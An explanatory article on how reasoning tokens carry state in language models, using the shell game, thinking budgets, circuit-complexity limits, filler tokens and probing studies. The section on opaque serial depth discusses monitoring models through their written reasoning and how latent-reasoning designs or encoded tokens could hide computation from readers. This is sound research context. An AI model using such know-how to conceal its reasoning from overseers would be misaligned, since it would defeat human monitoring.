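# Reasoning tokens, state tracking and what benchmarks measure when thinking is limited

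## State, reasoning tokens and thinking budgets

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Most current models write some working before they answer a question, such as steps, partial results and second thoughts. The tokens of this working are called reasoning tokens, "chain of thought" or "thinking". Generating them takes time and costs money, so the companies that offer models let users limit them, and researchers sometimes run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with a low limit. What a benchmark then measures depends on what the missing tokens would have done. On one account, they hold the changing facts of a problem, as a person might keep a running total on paper.

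### A shell game of five swaps

The shell game is one of the smallest problems in which the facts change. Three identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the left one. A player makes five swaps, each between two cups, then asks where the ball is.

| Swap | Cups exchanged | Ball before | Ball after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | left | middle |
| 2 | left and right | middle | middle |
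| 3 | left and middle | middle | left |
| 4 | left and right | left | right |
| 5 | left and middle | right | right |

As a list of positions, the game runs: left, middle, middle, left, right, right.

Each swap is an event. The state is whatever one must know at a given moment to continue the task correctly, which here is just the position of the ball. Someone who walks in after the third swap and hears "left" can finish the game without knowing what came before. Composition combines a new event with the previous state to obtain the next state. The same event can have different results depending on the state. Swaps 1, 3 and 5 are identical, but the first moves the ball from left to middle, the third moves it from middle to left, and the fifth leaves it under the right-hand cup. The order of events also matters, since the ball would finish in the middle if swaps 4 and 5 were reversed. State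 tracking means updating the state correctly through the whole sequence. Someone who guesses will name the correct cup one time in three, which is the chance level for this game.

Many less artificial tasks also involve tracking a state as events change it. In a running computer program, the events are lines of code and the state is the value of every variable. In chess, the events are moves and the state is the position on the board plus a few facts such as whose turn it is.

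### One forward pass or many

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. The input tokens enter at the bottom as lists of numbers, each layer transforms what it receives from the layer below, and the top layer produces the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) gave this as part of the reason models of the time struggled with multi-step calculation, because a model that must answer in one pass cannot spend more computation on a harder problem.

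The number of passes, on the other hand, can grow. After each pass the program appends the new token to the input and runs the stack again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, which takes a sequence and returns one token, and $\oplus$ means "append". The function $\mathcal{M}$ is the same at every step and has no memory of its earlier runs. (In practice the software keeps a cache of internal values to save work, but the cache contains nothing that the model could not recompute from the same tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare the arrangement to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. Such a person would soon start to write down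 intermediate results.

A model can also be given the five swaps as text and asked for a one-word answer. A direct answer has no reasoning tokens before it, so the whole reply is "right". The model has to combine the five swaps within the layers of a single pass, whether step by step or through some shortcut. Whether a fixed number of layers can do this for any number of swaps is a mathematical question, and for some versions of the game the answer is probably no.

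Alternatively, the reply can go like this: "Start: left. After swap 1: middle. After swap 2: middle. After swap 3: left. After swap 4: right. After swap 5: right. The ball is under the right cup." The forward pass that produces the position after swap 4 then has much less to do. It reads "left" from a few tokens back and the fourth swap from the question, and one composition gives "right". A game of fifty swaps would take more passes, but each would still need only one composition. Each pass would also have to find the right swap in a longer list, which is a separate task. Externalising an intermediate result means writing it as tokens so that later forward passes can read it.

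In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) showed models short videos of three cups and five swaps. The paper includes replies from Google's Gemini 3 Pro that list, for each swap, a time interval, the two cups that moved and the ball's new position. Some other models often returned only the final choice.

Writing the state down also helps keep small errors from adding up, a benefit Nye and colleagues had in mind. A value inside the network can drift a little at every step, but a written token is one word or another, so "middle" cannot be slightly off. However, a wrong word introduces an error into every step that relies on it, and nothing in the procedure checks the words. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the written trace as persistent working memory that does not constrain or validate the transitions from one state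 to the next.

### From scratchpads to effort levels

Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, a model learned to write the digits finished so far, followed by the letter C and the carry. After adding 9 and 7, it wrote 6 and "C: 1". The carry is state in the strict sense, since the next column would be wrong without it. For Python programs, the scratchpad alternated between the line of code that had just run and the values of the local variables after it. This is nearly the same as the table above, with variables in place of a ball.

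Soon afterwards, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write out their steps without any new training. They put a few worked examples before the question, and the model continued in the same style. The baseline used examples that gave only the answers, so the model answered directly. One task, labelled "state tracking", asks whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after Maybelle flips it and Shalonda does not. The worked solution counts the flips and checks whether the count is odd, instead of recording heads or tails after each person. Both methods work, so a model can track the state in more than one form, and someone who searches its reasoning for the "right" intermediate facts may be looking for the wrong ones.

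Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. One of their test sets was Tracking Shuffled Objects, a text version of the shell game that gives an initial arrangement of three objects and a series of exchanges, then asks for the final arrangement.

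Until September 2024, users mostly had to ask for written reasoning. That month OpenAI presented o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning (training in which outputs that earn a reward become more likely) to produce a chain of thought before every answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company decided to hide the raw chain from users and show them a model-generated summary. Developers who use OpenAI's models today still can't see the reasoning tokens, although OpenAI bills for them and says a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Outsiders therefore often know how much a model wrote but can't see whether it wrote down any positions.

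Once models reasoned by default, users needed a way to reduce this reasoning. Some models let users turn reasoning off, and some accept a thinking budget, which limits the number of tokens of reasoning a model may write before it answers. Google documents a thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists older Claude models, such as Opus 4.5, that still work this way. The newer control is the effort level, a named setting that influences how much a model reasons without fixing a number of tokens. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though a model may not support all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes thinking levels as relative guidelines.

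The strongest models increasingly don't let users turn thinking off. OpenAI lists "none" among the reasoning effort levels for GPT-5.6, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reject it. Google does not let users turn thinking off in Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request disables thinking or sets a manual token budget. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 can still run without thinking at high effort or below. For several leading models, no setting guarantees a direct answer. The closest option is low effort, but Anthropic notes that Claude still thinks at that level when a problem is difficult enough. A low-effort score on such a model may therefore combine direct answers with answers that followed short written reasoning, in unknown proportion. The ways of limiting thinking also have different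 side effects on a model's behaviour.

### What written steps carry and what scores show

Do reasoning tokens carry the state? And does a score with little thinking measure a model's native perception or its underlying ability?

The equation above shows that each pass receives only tokens, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning tokens carry the state. The input to every pass also includes the original question, with all five swaps. When the model writes its final answer, the last pass could in principle work out the position from those swaps without using the list of intermediate positions, even if that list is correct.

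The tokens may also carry the state in a form that a reader would miss. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on the earlier ones: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that appends one term at a time uses its own output as state. Another program could compute two terms per step and write only the second. A third could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back, so its record would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Each program arrives at 42. The shell-game equivalents would be a model that notes the position after every other swap, or one that writes "left" for right. The argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and it leaves open how much of the state real models externalise and in what code. But it does show that sensible-looking reasoning text is not enough to establish that the model uses the text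 to reach its answer. Testing that requires changing the text and checking whether the answer changes, or looking inside the model.

Scores at low effort can reflect more than a model's perception. In the video version of the shell game, a correct answer requires both perception, which here means extracting the events and objects from the video correctly (which two cups changed places, and when), and five compositions, even though people follow the cup with their eyes and have no sense of calculating anything. A model that answers directly must do both before its first word. If it registered every swap correctly but failed to combine them, its score would look the same as that of a model that couldn't make out the swaps. If its score then rose once it could write down positions, its perception would not have improved. Writing down positions doesn't correct perception errors either, because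 a list built on a misperceived swap will usually end at the wrong cup.

Liu and Lee point out that if the cups have different colours, the same motion no longer requires tracking, because a viewer can note the colour of the cup that covers the ball and find that colour in the last frame. This doesn't work with identical cups, and they argue that the task then belongs with following chess moves or the characters of a story, which people readily recognise as reasoning. They also suggest, without testing it, that eye movements help people in the same way that written positions help a model.

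This doesn't apply to every visual question. Reading a street sign involves no sequence of events, so a low-effort score on street signs may be a fair measure of perception. "Underlying ability" is harder to pin down, because it can mean what a model can do in one forward pass or what it can do when it is free to write. Direct answers measure the first by definition, but in a task with state the score mixes perception with composition. If the phrase means the second, testing at low effort restricts the ability being measured.

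## What theory says a model can track without writing

The whiteboard analogy and the equation in the previous section are both part of an account that Levy and colleagues call State over Tokens. The account does not specify how much a single pass can do, which in the analogy is how much thinking fits into ten seconds. Complexity theory gives a fairly precise answer, but it applies to benchmarks less directly than it first appears.

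### State and explanation

Levy and colleagues distinguish reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. The text often reads like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, but tokens can record a state without explaining anything. In the shell game, "left" after the third swap is enough to keep tracking the ball, although it omits which cups moved.

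The Catalan numbers are another example of a state that is readable and sufficient for the computation but doesn't fully explain it. The standard rule multiplies the first term by the last, the second by the second-last and so on, then adds the products: 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. Another well-known formula multiplies the latest term by a factor that depends only on its place in the sequence, which here gives 14×3 = 42. A program that follows either rule writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, so nobody can tell from this record which rule produced it. Under the second rule, the program computes 42 without using any of the terms before 14.

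### Circuits of fixed and growing depth

Theorists usually study a forward pass by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a computation must take even with unlimited parallelism. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers better than the grammars and automata of classical language theory do, because a transformer is a parallel computation with a fixed number of layers.

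The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The number of layers stays the same however long the input is, while the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates take a majority vote. Such circuits can work out whether a coin is heads up after a long list of steps, each of which either flips it or leaves it alone. For each possible total, one gate checks whether at least that many flips occurred, and a couple more layers determine whether the total is odd.

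In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, and the number of rounds, or depth, may grow with the logarithm of the input length $n$. A knockout tournament grows this way, since doubling the number of players adds one round. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and NC1 is widely conjectured, but not proved, to contain problems that TC0 does not.

A transformer's forward pass fits inside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted sum over the positions up to that point, and these circuits can multiply, divide and add up long lists of numbers. A fixed stack of such layers still has constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on this result in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, having proved it earlier for models whose numerical precision grows with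 the logarithm of the input length. The result holds for any choice of weights, so training cannot enable a model to solve problems outside TC0 when it answers directly. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a tighter limit for models that store each number in a fixed number of bits and round after every operation. These models can solve only what constant-depth circuits without majority gates can solve, so they cannot even track a coin through a long enough list of flips.

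### Five cups and three cups

Composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1. In the standard version, called the word problem for $S_5$ (the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects), the input is a list of rearrangements, and the task is to decide whether carrying them out in order returns every object to its starting position. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this problem is NC1-complete, which means that simple constant-depth circuits can translate any problem in NC1 into such a list. If TC0 circuits could solve this word problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

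A forward pass of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the five-object problem is not in TC0, so no fixed-depth transformer can answer it directly at every length. A shell game with five cups is no easier, although it asks about only one ball, because a model that could always name the ball's final cup could answer once for each starting cup and check whether every cup had returned to its original position.

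The usual game has three cups, though, and there the argument fails. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2 from the left, and count in a circle, so that −1 is the same as 2. Exchanging the left and middle cups then sends a ball at position $x$ to $1 - x$. Exchanging left and right sends it to $2 - x$, and exchanging middle and right sends it to $0 - x$. If $s_1$ to $s_5$ are the numbers (1, 2 or 0) that belong to the five swaps and $x_0$ is the starting position, the ball ends at

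$$x_5 = s_5 - s_4 + s_3 - s_2 + s_1 - x_0 \pmod 3.$$

The five-swap game in the previous section has the swap numbers 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and starts at 0. The sum is 1 − 2 + 1 − 2 + 1 − 0 = −1, which is position 2, the right-hand cup. This calculation doesn't use the ball's intermediate positions. The order of the swaps determines only the sign of each swap number, and a circuit can add all the terms at once. The same method works for any number of swaps, so the three-cup game is in TC0.

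Liu and Lee note that tracking fewer than five objects may allow shortcuts, and that with two objects one only has to know whether the number of swaps is odd. The rearrangements of up to four objects can be broken into stages within which order doesn't matter, so counting is enough. This breakdown is impossible for five or more objects, and mathematicians therefore call the group of their rearrangements "non-solvable".

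### The same result for video

Liu and Lee applied Barrington's result to video. Their theorem is about deciding whether five or more identical objects, moving on a grid of fixed size, all finish in their original places. It assumes that each frame shows the objects' positions plainly, that no object moves further than a distance $d$ between frames, and that any two objects stay more than $2d$ apart. Each object can then be matched to only one object in the next frame, so every pair of neighbouring frames gives one rearrangement. Composing these rearrangements in pairs, then composing the results in pairs until one remains, takes logarithmic depth, which puts the problem inside NC1.

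To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NC1, the paper describes how to turn any list of swaps between neighbouring objects into a video. In each swap, one object moves up, across and down into its neighbour's place, the neighbour takes the mirror-image path below, and the other objects stay still. A method that could track the objects in every such video could also solve the five-object word problem.

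If the conjecture is true, any model that answers directly must fail on some sufficiently long videos of five identical cups. The theorem's assumptions make perception easy, so the difficulty it identifies is in composition. But the theorem does not explain the near-chance scores Liu and Lee measured, because the videos in their experiments had two to four objects, usually three.

### What each written step adds

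Written tokens get around the depth limit because the model reads each one back in at its first layer. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. In their construction, the model simulates a circuit one gate at a time. Attention fetches the gate's two input values, the rest of the layer computes the gate, and the model writes the result as a token. About $T$ tokens are enough for a circuit of $T$ gates, however deep it is.

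The number of tokens matters, and it matters relative to the length of the input.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer of fixed depth can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any task with a fixed, finite set of states, including the five-cup game |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

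The last row comes from Merrill and Sabharwal. For the second row, Li and colleagues show that a logarithmic number of steps leaves their models in the same class as before. Ten yes-or-no tokens, for example, can take only 1,024 different forms, so for an input of length 1,024, a circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that agrees at every step with what the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal, under different assumptions, leave room for a small gain, but they found no concrete reasoning problem that would benefit.

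One token per swap is therefore enough for the five-cup game, but if the conjecture holds, a number of tokens logarithmic in the number of swaps is not, at least in the setting that Li and colleagues study. These results don't settle how far below one token per swap a model could go, for example by writing down the position only after every tenth swap. They do imply that a thinking budget that is more than enough for a short list of events can be too small for a long one.

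Above one token per input token, more writing always helps with something. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable number of steps $r(n)$ of at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}),$$

where $\mathrm{CoT}(r(n))$ is the class of problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to $r(n)$. Some problem, for instance, needs more than a number of steps proportional to $n$ but is solvable with $n^{1.01}$. Unlike the five-cup argument, this one rests on no unproved conjecture about circuits. It shows only that such problems exist, without showing that any particular benchmark contains one, and the proof technique does not work for budgets that grow more slowly than the input.

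Li and colleagues also tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch to compose rearrangements of five objects. Models that answered directly mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing a number from one to five, while models that learned to write the running composition could solve the task. The second group's training data contained all the intermediate results, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers trained further models to predict the same intermediate results at each position without reading them back as input. These models did not solve the five-object task, so the benefit there came from reading the intermediate results back in. The same training worked reasonably well for adding numbers modulo 7, a task that does fit in TC0.

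The positive results in the table show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The constructions also differ from ordinary models. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step, and Li and colleagues allow a different model for each input length. Models that answer directly can also fail to learn what they are able to express. Liu and Lee point out that deciding whether a number of swaps is odd lies within TC0, yet models find it hard to learn from final answers alone, because no small part of the input helps predict the answer.

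### Eight swaps in three rounds

The limit on direct answers applies to inputs that grow without bound. Each model has a fixed number of layers, and the theorem does not determine the input length at which that number becomes too small. For short sequences, the layers can be more than sufficient because swaps don't have to be composed from left to right. One can compose neighbouring pairs first, then combine the results in pairs.

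Five cups start in positions 1 to 5 and go through eight swaps: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 3 with 4, 1 with 2, 2 with 5, 1 with 3, and 3 with 4. Each row of the table covers a block of these swaps. It lists where the cups in positions 1 to 5 before the block, in that order, end up after it.

| Round | Swaps in the block | Cups 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 move to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3–4 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 |
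| 1 | 5–6 | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| 1 | 7–8 | 4, 2, 1, 3, 5 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 4, 1, 2, 5, 3 |
| 2 | 5–8 | 5, 4, 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 |

A ball that starts under cup 1 moves to position 4 in the first half of the game and to position 3 in the second. Following the ball one swap at a time gives the same answer but takes eight steps, with the ball at positions 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The method in the table takes only three rounds because the four compositions in round 1 don't depend on one another and can happen in the same layers. Sixty-four swaps would take six rounds, and 1,024 would take ten.

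In round 1, the ball's position before swap 5 is still unknown, so the row for swaps 5 and 6 has to record what would happen to every cup. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap doesn't need this extra information.

This works for much more than cups. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) cites a proof by Liu and others (a different Liu) that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any machine with finitely many states. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives sizes for a related problem, deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. A transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for networks of up to $2^{(d-20)/2}$ points, which is 1,024 points for 40 layers and about a million for 60.

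So a model with a few dozen layers can, in theory, track five or eight swaps, even with five cups. If it fails such a game when it answers directly, the theorem doesn't explain the failure. The model may have identified the swaps incorrectly, or it may never have learned to compose them in parallel, and complexity theory can't be used to determine which. The theory is more informative for very long sequences, because no fixed-depth model can track those by composition alone, even if it identifies every swap correctly.

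### Why dots don't replace written positions

If extra tokens help, they might do so even without relevant content. Tokens of this kind, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer, are called filler tokens. Each dot gets its own pass through the layers, so the model does more computation in total.

The computation that dots add runs in parallel with the rest, so it does not lengthen the chain of dependent steps. Inside a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The fifth layer at a dot can use what the fourth layer produced at an earlier dot, because those values are cached. But the top layer's results can reach the bottom layer only through the choice of the next token, which carries no information when that token is always a dot. A model with 40 layers can therefore do only 40 layers of work in sequence, even with a thousand dots.

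In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) use a problem called 3SUM to explain what dots are good for. In a simplified version, the input is a list of numbers, and the question is whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten. The model can use one dot to add the first and second numbers, another to add the first and third, and so on, checking at each dot whether a third number completes the sum. Twelve numbers make 66 pairs, which can all be checked in parallel. In their experiments, small transformers learned to use dots this way, but only with specially designed training data. The ball's position after swap 6, by contrast, depends on its position after swap 5, and a dot cannot pass that position back to the first layer.

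Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens stays inside TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves the converse, that such a transformer can solve everything in TC0. Filler tokens can therefore extend what a fixed-depth model does, but only within TC0. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes filler as extra workspace and contrasts it with running the same layers several times before each token, which adds serial depth. A transformer that has polynomially many filler tokens and repeats its layers a number of times proportional to $\log n$ can solve a class of problems that contains all of NC1, including the five-cup game.

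If filler tokens helped on a short tracking task, that would not contradict any of this. Composing swaps in pairs can be done in parallel, and extra positions might give a model more space to do it.

### Opaque serial depth

The results so far describe how depth must grow but don't give a number for any real model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They are interested in safety, because if long serial reasoning has to pass through written tokens, people can monitor a model by reading them. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one interpretable point and the next. For an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

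Brown-Cohen and colleagues define length as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Each gate performs one simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number, and counts as one unit of depth. Adding eight numbers takes three units, by the same tournament as before. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound. They worked out such bounds by hand, in terms of the number of tokens in the sequence, $T$, for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published.

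| Model | Upper bound on depth | At maximum sequence length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep. Doubling the sequence length has little effect, adding between 8 and 20 units.

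The 4,490 in the first row is an upper bound on what the architecture permits, not the number of swaps the model can track. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) obtained a bound of 1,954 for the same model, less than half as large. They allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they pack and merge operations where they can. Of the model's 26 layers, 22 contribute 73 units each and 4 contribute 79, so each layer uses more than 70 units on its own internal arithmetic. Producing the output token adds 32. The lower figure is also an upper bound, so a trained model may use far less for tracking anything.

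The measure can also mislead. Sheffield and colleagues found an unusually high value for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, because it repeats a small normalisation procedure many times in every layer. The repetitions add 12,200 units, but each one works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do any reasoning. The researchers regard this as a flaw in their definition.

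Comparisons between kinds of architecture are more robust. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in written tokens has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Some experimental designs differ greatly. In one, called COCONUT, the model feeds its final internal values straight back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the opaque depth by a thousand, and the model could follow a ball through a thousand swaps without writing down any positions. If such a model produced no reasoning tokens, it could still have done a long computation.

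Low opaque depth doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the state, either. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as interpretable if the model first learned its meaning from human-made material such as text or code, even if later training garbles the written reasoning. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training a model. Such a model still has to pass a long serial computation through its tokens, but those tokens may be in a code like the Catalan program that adds ten to every number.

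## What is found inside models that track state

Complexity theory sets limits on what a forward pass can compute, but it doesn't show what a particular trained model does within those limits. To find out, researchers read and alter the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. This requires full access to the model, so they use models with public weights, often small ones they have trained on a single task. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn that findings from these small models may not hold for large models trained on ordinary text.

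### Probing and causal intervention

A transformer's layers produce numbers called activations at each token. Suppose a model reads thousands of shell games. A researcher can record the activations at the end of the third swap in each game and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the ball's position from them. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Most probes are linear, which means they only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so they can't do much tracking of their own. If the probe predicts the right cup in new games far more often than the one time in three expected by chance, the activations contain information about the ball's position.

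The model may not use that information, though. It could compute the position as a by-product and derive its answer from something else. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the position may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Causal intervention means changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. One version, activation patching, needs two games that differ in one swap. Game A ends with the ball on the left and game B with the ball on the right. The researcher runs game A and stores its activations, then runs game B and overwrites some of its activations with the stored ones. If the answer moves from "right" towards "left", the overwritten activations helped to produce it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the shift as

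$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_B}{D_A - D_B}$$

where $D$ is the log-probability of "left" minus the log-probability of "right". The result is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the answer to game A.

### Seven boxes and one question

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what ordinary pretrained models do when they have to answer directly. It studies Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. These are full-size models, although none is recent. Most of the detailed experiments used CodeLlama-13B.

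In the task, a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes changes to them. For example, Box 1 contains a peach, then a watch is added to Box 1 and a jar is removed from Box 2. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model should continue with the peach and the watch.

If the model updated the state after every event, it would have the contents of all seven boxes ready by the end. The researchers looked for this with probes on the last token, "the". They trained one probe for each of the 100 possible objects to predict which box the object was in, if any. For objects that the text mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time on CodeLlama, where guessing would give about 12%. A second set of probes predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about, and their accuracy was close to 90%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Llama-3.1-70B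 showed the same pattern.

Tang and colleagues found no evidence that the model applies the changes to that one box in order, one layer after another. If it did, probes should find the box's earlier contents in lower layers and its final contents in higher ones, but the probes showed no such progression. The researchers also found little trace of running contents at the box numbers within individual sentences. The probes' 88% accuracy there on CodeLlama was misleading, because most objects are absent from any given box and a probe can score well by predicting absence. Only 13% of the objects that the probes placed in a box were really there.

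The researchers conclude that when the question arrives, the models gather the relevant information from the whole text in parallel at the last token, rather than tracking the boxes event by event.

Patching showed part of how this works for objects that the text puts into a box. In one example, Box 1 held an apple from the start and later received a photo. The researchers patched in activations from another text, in which the objects in Box 1 came second in the opening list and first among the additions. The model then named the jade, which was second in the original text's opening list, or the map, which was the first object added in the original text. The middle layers had passed on the answer's position in the text, and later layers copied the object at that position.

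### A removal tag that ignores the box

Removal is harder to study because the correct result is that a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues noticed that a removed object dropped relative to the other objects in the model's ranking of possible next words, even when the question was about a different box. They suspected that the model tags the object as removed and later suppresses it everywhere.

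To find the tag, they trained probes to classify each pair of object and box as absent, present or removed. The probes could read "removed" at two places in the sentence about the removal, the object's name and the box number, and did somewhat better at the box number. The researchers then erased the information the probes had read. Erasing it at the object's name in the early layers brought the removed object back into the answer. When they erased it at the box number, the object stayed out of the answer, so the model didn't use the information there even though the probes could read it easily.

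The tag that matters is therefore attached to the object regardless of its box. This causes no errors in the original dataset, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would cause errors, and wrote 300 texts for each. The last two columns give the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
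|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that doesn't contain the object | The hat is in Box 3. The text removes it from Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
| The same kind of object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0 and asks about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| An object that returns | The text removes the peach from Box 1, puts it in Box 0 and asks about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

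The larger model almost never failed in the third situation, so the prediction did not hold there. Erasing the tag in a single layer repaired between 59% and 74% of the failures in the first two situations. In the third, it repaired only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two events right there.

These errors arise because the models combine events using a rule that works only in the usual cases. They cannot come from perception, since the text states every event in plain words.

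But the models were not good at the task. With the bare prompt used in most of the experiments, CodeLlama gave a completely correct answer less than a quarter of the time, regardless of how many changes affected the box. Llama did much better after two worked examples, but its accuracy fell from 91% with one relevant change to 57% with seven. The analyses of single operations mostly used texts for which the model's first word was correct. A model that tracks long sequences reliably may use a different method.

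### Trees and parity

Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of their task discourages step-by-step tracking, because the description of each change includes the name of the object it affects. In the shell game, the description of a swap mentions two cups but never the ball, so a model can't find the ball by looking up where the text last mentioned it. Li, Guo and Andreas used a permutation task that is closer to the shell game. They trained small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after each rearrangement without reading their own earlier answers.

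The researchers first predicted the probing and patching results for several possible algorithms. If a model composed one rearrangement per layer, the number of arrangements a probe could read would grow steadily from layer to layer. If it composed them pair by pair in a tree, as in the eight-swap example earlier, the number would double with each layer. The probing results showed roughly this doubling. In the patching experiments, the stretch of early tokens that no longer affected the answer also grew exponentially with depth.

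Some models used only the tree. Others began with a shortcut, working out in the early layers whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (the arrangement's parity). This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and a tree-like process then narrowed down the rest. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned, and training on parity beforehand pushed models towards the shortcut. Models that used only the tree generally handled longer sequences better, but accuracy in both groups dropped steeply somewhere beyond the training length.

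The researchers found no sign of step-by-step tracking. They also found no model that solved the three-object task entirely in parallel, although the alternating sum in the previous section shows that this is possible. Their evidence is consistent with the tree and parity methods but doesn't prove that the models use exactly these. They leave open whether models do anything similar with ordinary language.

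### How a model uses the steps it has written

A model that writes down the state after each event still has to combine the latest state with the next event. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) worked out how a toy transformer does this. The transformer had two layers with one attention head each, and it learned to write the running result of simple tasks such as parity.

In shell-game terms, suppose the model has just written the ball's position after swap 3. The current token therefore contains the state, and the model still needs swap 4 from the question. The first attention head locates the marker at the end of the question, and the model uses the distance from that marker to the current token to compute that it is on step 4. The second head then fetches the fourth swap, and the rest of the second layer combines it with the position. The researchers call this arrangement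 an iteration head. In this circuit the heads attend to the end marker and the original input, whereas Pan and colleagues describe iteration heads as attending to the model's earlier written steps.

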